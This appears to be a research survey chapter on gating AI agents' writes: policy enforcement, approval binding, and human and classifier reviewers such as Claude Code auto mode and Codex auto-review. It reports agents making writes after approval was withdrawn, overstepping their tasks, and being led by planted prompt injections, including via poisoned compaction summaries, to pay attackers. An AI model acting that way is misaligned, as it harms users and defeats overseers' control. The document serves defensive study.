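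### Checking the procedure before the write

A customer-service agent can break its company's policy even when nobody is attacking it, for instance by changing a booking before the customer has confirmed. τ²-bench, another benchmark, simulates customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company and supplies each company's policy. When Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on this benchmark, the share of the agent's writes that broke a policy clause fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. More than half of the shop's remaining violations were of two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules.

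*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns the policy into a flowchart. Before the agent answers each message, a second model works out which step the customer's request has reached and tells the agent the next one. The agent can't use a tool that makes changes until the earlier steps are confirmed. The customer can give consent in the conversation, but eligibility has to be confirmed by a tool result.

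With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the share of tasks it got right in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%, averaged over the three companies. Most of the gain came from the telecoms company, whose policy sets out long troubleshooting procedures. Its share rose from 19% to 61%, while the shop's barely changed.

In the version that Kang and colleagues tested, PolicyGuide stops only the first unauthorised write after each customer message and reminds the agent what is missing. It then lets further writes through until the customer's next message, so an agent that ignores the reminder and tries again will succeed. The second model can also misjudge whether a step is complete.

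PolicyGuide correctly handled 92% of the airline tasks where the agent should have refused the customer in all four attempts. PolicyGuard, an earlier system in which a model checks each proposed write against a list, handled all of them correctly. However, PolicyGuide completed 35% of the changes that the policy allowed, compared with 19% for PolicyGuard. It would make sense to guide the agent with a flowchart and have a separate gate make a binding decision on each write.

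### Policies that a model writes for each task

The policies described so far stay the same whatever the user asks for. Progent, a system that Shi and colleagues published in 2025, has a model write a new policy for each task. If the user asks what they spent in March, the policy lets the agent read transactions but not make payments. The model writes the policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything hostile, and ordinary code enforces it.

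According to Yu and colleagues, Progent's developers reported that model-written policies cut AgentDojo's attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and lowered task completion by about three points. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the banking suite, with Gemma as both the agent and the policy writer, attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6% and ordinary task completion fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the 16 attacks that still succeeded were in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill without giving the account number, so the policy couldn't restrict the payment to the correct account.

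Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also found that Progent's policies often blocked legitimate calls because they allowed only the values that the model had anticipated. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 68% of ordinary tasks under Progent and 78% under AgentCap. Both re-runs come from people with a competing system, though both show that Progent reduces the completion of ordinary tasks by more than its developers reported.

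A policy written for one task also fits the next one badly. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, gave an agent two requests in a row, with no attacks. The agent finished the second task in 7 of 60 sessions when the policy stayed fixed after the first request, and in 41 when a model derived a new policy for each request. An assistant that works all day can't really use a fixed policy of this kind.

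Deriving the policy again is risky because the request may no longer be in the user's own words. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the application has a model summarise the earlier part, a step called compaction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Codex both insert the summary as if it were a message from the user, and did so in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded. Progent uses the latest user message to decide what to allow, so after a compaction it uses the summary, which may repeat text from a document that an attacker wrote.

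In one example, a user asks about their spending, and a planted transaction record contains an instruction to pay a stranger. Progent blocks the payment. When the agent's context is then compacted, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work, and the next policy permits it. Across 100 attacked runs in which a small model wrote the summaries, 31 attacks succeeded after compaction with Progent on, compared with 33 with no protection.

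Stronger models write safer summaries. They flagged planted instructions as suspicious in 219 of 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged false information. In another test, the user gave the landlord's account number, a planted notice stated a different one, and the user later asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies derived from the summary allowed payment to the false account in 290 of 320 cases, while policies derived from the user's own messages never allowed it.

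Fei and colleagues prove that no better summary or filter can fully solve this. For any check that sees only the text and not who wrote it:

P(accept a genuine record) − P(accept a forged one) ≤ d

Here d is the total variation distance, which measures how well the two kinds of text can be told apart. It is 1 if they never look alike and 0 if they are indistinguishable. If a forged notice looks exactly like a real one, the check must accept both equally often.

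Fei and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent read the summary but derive the policy only from the user's own messages. Software tags each message cryptographically when it arrives, so that it can detect if one is later altered, reordered or dropped. If a tag doesn't match, the policy permits nothing. In 40 attacked runs in which the agent read the summary, this cut successful attacks from seven to none, and the agent completed more of the users' tasks. They tested the remedy on replayed sessions, not in a working product. It can't help if the user tells the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives.

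Progent can also update its policy from what the agent reads during a task, which gives hostile text another way to widen the policy. In the rent test, these updates added a payment to the false account in 8 of 80 sessions before any compaction. Hagverdiyev notes in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) that a revised version of Progent requires approval for any update that expands the agent's permissions.

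### Sending the same request through different gates

A difference between runs with and without a gate may come from the gate or from the model, which may behave differently each time. Yu and colleagues also tried a harder attack on the banking suite, in which the planted text claimed that the user had approved the payment. The agent attempted the payment in 61 of 144 runs with the gate and 55 without it. The gate probably did not cause the difference, because the two sets of runs were separate and the model's choices varied.

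Hagverdiyev avoids this by recording the model's request once. The model reads the hostile text and proposes a call, and the software freezes that call. It then resets the simulated service and submits the identical call under four arrangements: a token that allows any action, a token limited to the task, a limited token that only its holder can use, and Open Policy Agent enforcing the same limits. Whether a harmful call executes can then be written as:

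H = C × Y

C is 1 if the model asked for something outside its task. Y, the only one of the two that a gate can change, is 1 if the service carried out the request.

Five small models worked through 128 scenarios and made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. Of these, 1,649 executed with the broad token, and none executed under any of the three limited arrangements. The other 405 failed even with the broad token, so their failure under the limited arrangements is not evidence that gating works.

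Counting only the requests that execute, rather than all those a model makes, can change which model looks safer. Gemma 3 4B made 636 requests outside its task and Llama 3.1 8B made 522, but 484 of Llama's executed, compared with 454 of Gemma's. A test that counted only executed requests would have rated Gemma as harder to mislead.

Hagverdiyev points out that the zeros were to be expected, because the tokens allowed only what the task needed and the test counted only requests that went beyond it. Open Policy Agent did no better than a limited token because it enforced the same limits. None of these arrangements could stop misuse within the task. For example, the agent made the same legitimate payment twice in an early trial.

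### Small models, home-made policies and fixed attacks

A weak agent can make a gate look better than it is. Hagverdiyev also ran six AgentDojo tasks with a model of only three billion parameters, and successful attacks fell from 11 of 24 runs to none when the agent had limited permissions. But in those 24 limited runs, the agent completed the user's task in six and reached the hostile text in only 17, so the other seven didn't test the gate.

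The strongest agent in any of these gate tests was GPT-5.4, which is older than the GPT-6 models whose overreach the first section described. Code that blocks a transfer will block it for any model, but a more capable agent may be better at finding harmful actions that the rules permit. The Llama agent already made more diverted payments than the Gemma agent under identical rules.

The people who built ScopeGate wrote its policy and test calls, and the fixed AgentDojo policies also came from the gates' builders. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote theirs from the benchmark's list of tasks before the test runs. Yu and colleagues revised their banking policy once, after seeing that it blocked ordinary tasks, and say they did so without consulting the attacked runs. Their policies for the other three suites are less independent of the attacks. Several clauses name the attackers' targets in those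 suites, and they designed some of NOMOS's conditions and checks with those suites in mind. Both teams also knew what work the agent would have to do. A company doesn't have a complete list of next month's requests, so its gate will probably refuse more legitimate work than these did, or its staff will loosen the rules to avoid that.

AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed, and they can only change text inside existing records. They can't create a new record, such as an incoming payment from a stranger, which might make that stranger a known payee under NOMOS's banking rule. Yu and colleagues suggest that a policy should consider the direction of past payments, for example by trusting only people the user has paid. Their harder attack got no money to the attacker's account, but in 7 of 144 runs the agent paid a known payee instead. They wrote that attack themselves and describe it as an internal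 stress test.

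## Tying an approval to the exact change

Approval binding ties an approval to one exact change, so that it can't authorise a different one. When the shop's policy returns "ask" for a $200 refund, the call waits until a person decides, but the agent may keep working and the order may change in the meantime. Before the refund runs, the gate must check that a person approved this amount to this card, and that the facts behind the decision are still true.

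### From preview to write

The agent does its analysis with a read-only credential, then produces a preview that fully describes the change it proposes. For a refund, the preview lists the order number, amount and card. For software or settings, it is usually a diff, which lists the lines the change would add and remove. A reviewer then approves or rejects the proposal. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that LangChain also lets the reviewer edit an action's parameters before approving it. After an edit, the gate must run the reviewer's version and refuse the agent's original.

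A separate component then makes the change, and only that component holds the write credential. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that before agents, the person who approved a code change on GitHub typically held the credential used to merge it into the shared version. An agent's process may now hold that credential while the reviewer reads the diff elsewhere, so the agent can merge the change without approval.

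Many approval steps only pause the agent. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) presents IBM's CUGA agent, which checks whether the code it has written uses sensitive tools and, if so, waits for a person to confirm. The agent then resumes, which is safe only if it does what the reviewer saw.

### How an approval comes loose from the change

Somebody may edit a change after a reviewer has approved it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories about since-fixed faults in OpenClaw, Claude Code and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent). In five, an approval still applied after a later change. For example, one OpenClaw approval covered a script by name, so it remained valid after somebody rewrote the script. The fix compares the script with a snapshot taken at approval. In the other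 12, nothing had changed, but the product ran something the approval had never covered, such as arguments that the approval text left out. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't indicate how common such faults are in other products.

The target may also change while the call stays the same. If a colleague refunds the order by phone while the agent's $200 request is waiting for approval, the customer could be refunded twice. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, five models each sent two changes to a support ticket in one message, both approved for version 7 of the ticket. The first change created version 8, but LangChain still applied the second in all five cases.

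An approver may withdraw consent, or lose the right to give it, before the approved call runs. LangChain's approval software and OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, run the call without checking the approval again. This problem is older than agents. In 2024, the developers of Jenkins, a tool for building software, fixed a fault that let a user rerun a script after its approval had been revoked.

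Finally, one approval may authorise several writes. Marking each authorisation token as used prevents its reuse, but *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) explains that a retry may obtain a fresh token from the same approval. One approval could then authorise two $200 refunds, so the software has to count uses of the approval itself.

A log entry such as "Alice approved" prevents none of these problems, because it doesn't record the version she saw, the rules in force or the action she meant to allow.

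### The four conditions of a guarded commit

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose storing each approval as a record that software must check before it acts. The record goes into a ledger where the software can add entries but can't change existing ones. Each record includes the evidence the reviewer saw, the reviewer's identity and credentials, the policy version and the time. A component called the commit adapter holds the write credential and makes the change only if four conditions hold.

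1. **The run passed the required approval.** A workflow can branch, so a change to documentation might need one kind of reviewer and a change to deployment settings another. The adapter checks that the path the run took included the right approval for that path. The software running the workflow reports the path, never the model.
2. **The policy version is fixed.** The system fixes the policy version and the visible part of the ledger when the transaction begins, and the decision must have been made under both.
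3. **The artefact matches its hash.** A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit produces a different one. If the reviewer edits the proposal, the record holds hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.
4. **Any reuse of a past decision is valid.** The policy version and the normalised context must match those of the earlier decision, and the earlier reviewer's credentials must still be sufficient. Each reuse gets its own record, which points back to the original decision. If a written rule replaces the reviewer, the checks declared for that rule must pass.

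If a condition fails, the adapter blocks the action, and the workflow can ask for a new review.

Fixing the policy version makes a decision easy to reconstruct, but if the shop lowers its refund limit while a request is waiting, the adapter apparently still applies the old limit to that request. The four conditions also don't include a check that a fresh approval is still in force. For payments, the shop should add that check and one against the current refund limit.

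The design works only if the agent can't reach the credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with access to the user's credentials, so an agent could bypass the adapter. They suggest giving only the adapter a short-lived token that works for one transaction, one action and one artefact. They don't cover approvals that need several people.

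### Replaying 271,035 decisions

Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 public traces to test whether ordinary review records contain enough information for this design. The traces covered 33,056 code changes written by agents, 236,532 machine translations that people edited for Wikipedia, and the suggestions and decisions from 1,447 sessions in a writing-assistant dataset. The recomputed hash matched in all 252,386 traces that included the artefact.

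They also simulated skipping some reviews, first by reusing a past decision when the context matched exactly, then by adding rules for low-risk cases. Disagreement is the share of all decisions that differed from the human reviewer's.

| Traces | Reviews avoided by reuse | Disagreement | Reviews avoided with rules added | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
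| Translations | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

The translation rule skipped review for short passages on low-risk subjects that passed automatic checks of terminology and structure. It avoided another 8.21% of reviews and added 5.20 percentage points of disagreement, so human reviewers had decided differently in about 63% of the cases it let through. The ledger made it possible to trace the extra disagreement to this rule.

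Even exact reuse was unreliable for writing suggestions, where about 38% of the reused decisions differed from the human's, partly because of taste. Reuse would also be a bad idea for refunds, because a second identical request is quite likely to be a duplicate.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say the replay shows that the design is feasible, but not that it is superior in deployment. They didn't compare it with a working approval system. The traces contained no proof of reviewers' credentials, so the reuse figures measure only how often a context recurred. The path check correctly sorted all 999 plans, but the researchers had generated the plans and their faults themselves.

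### When authority changes before the write

Santos-Grueiro's design, commit-time authorisation, combines the decisive check and the write in one indivisible step. At that moment, the approval must be in force and specify the exact change, the facts it was based on must still be true, and any earlier steps must be complete. The request must also match the approved change and have arrived by a route that is still permitted.

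One approval has to meet all these conditions. Suppose Alice approves a refund when the order is at version 7. The order changes to version 8, and Bob approves the refund for that version but then withdraws. A program that checks each condition separately finds a live approval (Alice's) and a current version (the one Bob approved), and allows the refund, although nobody's approval still covers it. In symbols, with J for an approval and k for a condition, the gate needs the first of these statements and has checked only the second:

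∃J ∀k: J meets k

∀k ∃J: J meets k

Santos-Grueiro found this mixing of approvals only in cases built to produce it, but there is a simple remedy, which is to require every piece of evidence to include a reference to the approval it belongs to.

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice for themselves that an approval no longer holds. Five models were given 18 tasks involving lasting changes to simulated services. The prompt allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. The table shows the number of runs without a gate in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change.

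| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused some of its runs as possible cyber misuse, so they may not be representative.

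The first column is partly unfair to the models, because in many runs they had no way to discover the change. But their reading tools could have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and in those tasks GPT-5.6 Sol completed 8 without authority and Sonnet completed 9. The status tool helped mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice happened because it had sent the write together with the preparation, before the notice could arrive. Operators should send notices but can't rely on them, because an approval may lapse after the agent's last check.

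Ordinary benchmarks can miss writes that an agent makes after its approval has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and withdrew it just before the first write. Four of the models made the unauthorised change in every run, and the official scorer gave them full credit because it checked only the final database.

Agents can also fail to carry out an action that has been approved. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), agents completed 293 of 300 approved actions and none of 300 denied ones. In some of the seven failures, the agent asked again for approval it already had, and in one it confused the address in a customer's profile with the address on an order. Binding an approval to the exact change wouldn't make the agent complete the action, but it would block a write to the wrong address.

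### Which checks stopped unauthorised writes

Another of Santos-Grueiro's tests kept approvals in one service and support tickets in another. The ticket stayed at version 7, and only the approval changed. Each combination of check and case gave the same result in all 15 runs.

| Check | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn between the check and the write |
|---|---|---|
| None | Applied | Applied |
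| Ticket version compared during the write | Applied | Applied |
| Both services read again before the write | Refused | Applied |
| CommitGate with a single-use reservation | Refused | Refused |

Checking the ticket's version didn't catch a withdrawn approval, because the ticket itself hadn't changed. Reading both services again caught approvals withdrawn before that reading, but not those withdrawn between the reading and the write. Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, closes this gap. The approval service issues a reservation for one exact change, and the ticket service uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. All the checks allowed writes with a valid approval, including a new approval that replaced a withdrawn one.

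A service that performs the full check itself during the write is just as safe without CommitGate. On average, CommitGate took less than a millisecond of a process lasting around 50 milliseconds. Its perfect record was to be expected, since the services and the scoring applied the same rules. The tests show where a check has to happen, but they don't measure how often a company would write the right rules.

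An agent can keep working after a refusal. In coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet, Santos-Grueiro silently withdrew permission to publish to the live system. When the service checked only the state of the code, the agents published there in all 12 runs. When it also checked the approval, they never did, and in 11 of 12 runs they published to a test system as instructed, for which they had separate permission.

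### A saved Terraform plan

Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp, changes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Suppose an agent edits the description to add a server and an auto-scaling group, a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand. The agent hands over only the edited description, and an automated pipeline runs these commands:

```
terraform plan -out=tfplan
sha256sum tfplan
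terraform show -json tfplan > tfplan.json
opa exec --decision terraform/analysis/authz --bundle policy/ tfplan.json
terraform show tfplan
terraform apply tfplan
```

The first command works out the changes and saves them in a plan file, and the second hashes it. The next two convert the plan to JSON and check it with OPA. The fifth prints the plan for the reviewer, and the pipeline stores the reviewer's approval with the hash. A separate job then recomputes the hash and runs the last command only if it matches the stored one. Only this job holds the cloud account's write credential.

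Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* includes a sample policy that scores a plan by how much it could disrupt. Creating a server adds 1 point and deleting one adds 10. For an auto-scaling group, the scores are 10 and 100. The policy accepts a total below 30 if the plan doesn't touch IAM, AWS's system for managing permissions. The agent's plan scores 11 and passes, while a plan to create three auto-scaling groups and a server would score 31 and fail.

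The sample needs work before anyone uses it on a live system. It gives points only for servers and auto-scaling groups, so a plan that deletes a database scores zero and passes. Its IAM check looks for a resource type called exactly `aws_iam`, so it would miss real types such as `aws_iam_role`. A stricter policy would refuse any resource type it doesn't list. Some values, such as a new server's address, don't exist until Terraform makes the change, so neither OPA nor the reviewer can check them.

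The plan shows the reviewer all the changes together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving calls one at a time can hide a forbidden result, because each call may be acceptable by itself. It proposes showing the reviewer the combined effect of the pending action and earlier ones. Reviewers may still not read what they are shown (see "Human and automated reviewers of proposed writes").

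The final `terraform apply` command must name the saved plan file. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform treats passing the file as approval and doesn't prompt for confirmation, even before deleting something. Without the file, it makes a new plan, and with `-auto-approve` it carries out that plan before anyone has seen it. Terraform doesn't check whether a person approved the saved file, so the pipeline has to.

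Terraform checks whether its own record of the infrastructure, called the state, has changed since a plan was saved. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, apparentlymart explained that each snapshot of the state has a lineage, which identifies the series, and a serial number, which rises with every new snapshot. A saved plan contains both, and Terraform refuses to apply it unless both match the latest snapshot. If the agent's plan has serial 41 and a colleague's change then produces snapshot 42, the apply job stops with the error "Saved plan is stale". The pipeline should then make a new plan, show the reviewer how it differs from the old one, and ask for a new approval.

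This check misses changes made outside Terraform. If an engineer deletes a server through AWS's website, the serial stays at 41. Applying a saved plan doesn't trigger a refresh either, as mazino2d notes in *09 terraform workflow*. Just before applying the plan, the pipeline can run `terraform plan -refresh-only`, which looks for outside changes without altering the state. If it finds any, the pipeline can stop. Someone could still make a change in the short time between this check and the apply, so the shop should also restrict who can change the infrastructure by hand.

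If the plan and apply jobs run on different machines, HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends archiving the whole working directory after planning and unpacking it at the same path before applying. The archive needs restricted access because plan files can contain sensitive data.

### Expiry, retries and undo windows

An approval should expire because no gate tracks every fact behind it. Terraform's check would accept a six-month-old plan if the state hadn't changed, so the pipeline needs its own time limit, perhaps a day. A reservation like CommitGate's covers only the last step, so it can expire much sooner. If somebody withdraws the approval after the service has issued the reservation, the reservation remains usable. A write can therefore occur up to τ + 2ε after the withdrawal, where τ is the reservation's lifetime and ε is the largest error in either service's clock.

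An approval that expires too soon blocks valid work. In Santos-Grueiro's load tests, almost nothing finished within 100 milliseconds when 16 workers shared one client process, because the typical delay before an approval was used was 342 milliseconds. When each worker had its own process and they wrote to different targets, over 95% finished in time. When all 16 wrote to the same target, only one could succeed even with ten seconds, because the first write changed the version that the other approvals were tied to.

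Retries need a different safeguard, an idempotency key. If the connection times out after the adapter sends the approved $200 refund, the payment may or may not have gone through, and the adapter can safely try again only with the same key. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the key from the hash of the approval record, so every retry of one approved refund carries the same key. If the agent made a new key for each attempt, the service would process a retry as a separate refund.

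The payment service has to honour the key, and retries must stop before the service discards it. If the service can't recognise duplicates, someone should check whether the first refund went through before the adapter tries again. Payment systems can also tie the customer's authentication to the amount and payee (see "Medical records, prescriptions and payments").

An undo window gives staff time to cancel an approved change before it becomes final. The shop could hold each approved refund for 30 minutes before sending it to the payment service. The gate must then run its final check at the end of the 30 minutes, because the order or the approval may change during the delay. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes another approach for coding agents, in which the software runs a command first and gives a reviewing model a report of its effects. If the model approves, the software keeps the resulting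 state, so nothing can change between the preview and the write. This works for file edits but not for sending email, because running the command would send the email before the model had reviewed it.

After the window closes, undoing a change means making another one, which needs its own preview and approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues require any rule that skips human review to state how staff would reverse its mistakes. Terraform makes this harder because, according to KodeKloud's training notes, it doesn't automatically roll back an operation that fails partway. The changes already made stay in place, and the pipeline has to plan again from there. If the agent's change deleted a database, restoring the old description would create an empty database, and the shop would need a backup to recover its data.

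## Human and automated reviewers of proposed writes

Tying an approval to one exact change doesn't help much if the reviewer approves whatever appears on the screen. People tend to do this after many similar requests, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts.

The way people configure the software is better evidence of carelessness than that figure, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review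 of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run any command that begins with "python", which can start almost any program. A gate that requires approval too often can therefore give less protection than one that rarely requires it.

### A study with planted commands

To test human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session in a test environment, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

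The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The testers had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake wouldn't have hurt them. They may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. An engineer working on her own company's database would probably do better, though nobody has measured by how much. The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch, because it compares each action with the user's request, and a planted command is likely to be unrelated to that request. Anthropic's post doesn't include the list of commands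 or the number of harmless ones each reviewer stopped.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study in the post announcing auto mode as the default, which also reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. Willison recalls that a month earlier Anthropic's Cat Wu had promised evaluations and said the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". Still, the artificial setting does not easily explain a gap as large as the one between 143 and 937, and the decline over a session fits what people say about their own clicking.

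Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions from May and June that its safety software flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### How auto mode reviews an action

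Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and later for every plan. In this mode, read-only tools run without review. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because a developer can inspect and undo them through version control. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and edits elsewhere mostly go to the classifier. A user's narrow rules, such as one allowing a particular test command, still apply, but auto mode suspends rules that would allow nearly any command.

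Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes a two-stage review. In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

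The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval, or the output of tools, where an attacker could have planted instructions. Without this context, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it. But when Anthropic tried giving the classifier everything, it became worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. The company has since added a few selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public. A separate check scans tool outputs for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

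Under the classifier's rules, a general request doesn't authorise a specific dangerous action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't permit a force-push (overwriting the code's shared history), but "force-push this branch" does. For a few actions, mainly sending private data outside, no request is enough, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval, or stops if the run is unattended. If the reviewing server returns no verdict, the gate fails closed and Claude Code refuses the action.

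### Why the measured error rates differ

The March post gives error rates from three samples. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, collected from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. With so small a sample, the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Auto mode also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent.

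Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a far higher miss rate in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine clean-up work, such as cancelling "my stale job", in simulated environments where similarly named jobs belonged to other people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 changes, of which 142 affected something the user hadn't authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through.

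| Changes attempted | Unauthorised changes let through | Authorised changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that it did not review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions arose in ordinary work, while this test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side and often described them vaguely. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the 81% with the 17%. To answer correctly, the classifier would often have needed to know who owned a job, and that information was in the tool outputs it doesn't receive. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch post, had already warned that the classifier may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous.

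The classifier also doesn't review file edits inside the project folder, which made up more than a third of the changes. Edits to source code are easy to undo, but saving an edit to a file that controls a live system may change that system at once. An operator can keep files that control live systems outside the project folder or require a person's approval for edits to them. The unreviewed edits explain only part of the 81%, because the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised changes it did review.

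The stress test used only one model and ran each request only once. A language model graded the actions and agreed with a human checker on 44 of 50. The test also dates from April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In later tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after the changes.

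A human or model reviewer that reads only the text of a command can also miss what the command will do. For example, `make clean` runs clean-up steps stored in a project file, which might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* tested several reviewers on 682 coding tasks, each with a specific way of causing harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no reviewer, 14.8% with auto mode, and 6.7% with Caper, the run-first system by Wu, Chen and colleagues described in the previous section. Their version of auto mode used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the 14.8% doesn't measure Anthropic's shipped product.

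### Codex auto-review

Codex has a similar reviewer, but according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it handles only the requests for which Codex would otherwise have to ask a person. These are mostly requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox. The reviewer does not check actions that the sandbox already allows.

The reviewer is a second Codex agent with a narrower task. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it usually receives the main agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs, and it can read files to check a fact, so it could look up who owns a job. It also reads text that an attacker may have written, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Anthropic's classifier did worse in the company's own test when it received this extra material, but Trębacz and colleagues report no such comparison for Codex's reviewer.

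When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex must find a safer approach or ask the user. Codex ends the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Of the other 720, the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and asked the user after the other three, so people received three questions instead of 720.

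In separate tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved and refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. The reviewer may have been right not to approve some of the remaining 0.9% of user-approved requests, because users who approve nearly everything will have approved some that deserved a refusal.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with auto-review, and 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against the Claude models. Nearly all of the resistance in the Claude tests therefore came from the models, so the results reveal little about the classifier. OpenAI also released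 a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### Ten dangerous requests among 10,000

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. At the rates in Anthropic's study, people would stop about 1.4 of the dangerous requests (10 × 0.136), and the classifier would stop about 8.9 (10 × 0.89). If the classifier also wrongly blocks 0.4% of the other 9,990, or about 40 requests, fewer than one in five of its blocks would concern a real danger. That rate is tolerable for a coding agent, which can usually try another way, but wrongly blocking a refund might matter more because a customer is waiting for it.

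The result depends heavily on which test supplies the rates.

| Source of the rates | Dangerous requests stopped, of 10 | Needless stops, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| People in Anthropic's study | 1.4 | Not reported |
| Classifier in Anthropic's study | 8.9 | Not reported |
| Classifier in the March post | 8.3 | 40 |
| Auto mode in the stress test | 1.9 | About 1,980 |

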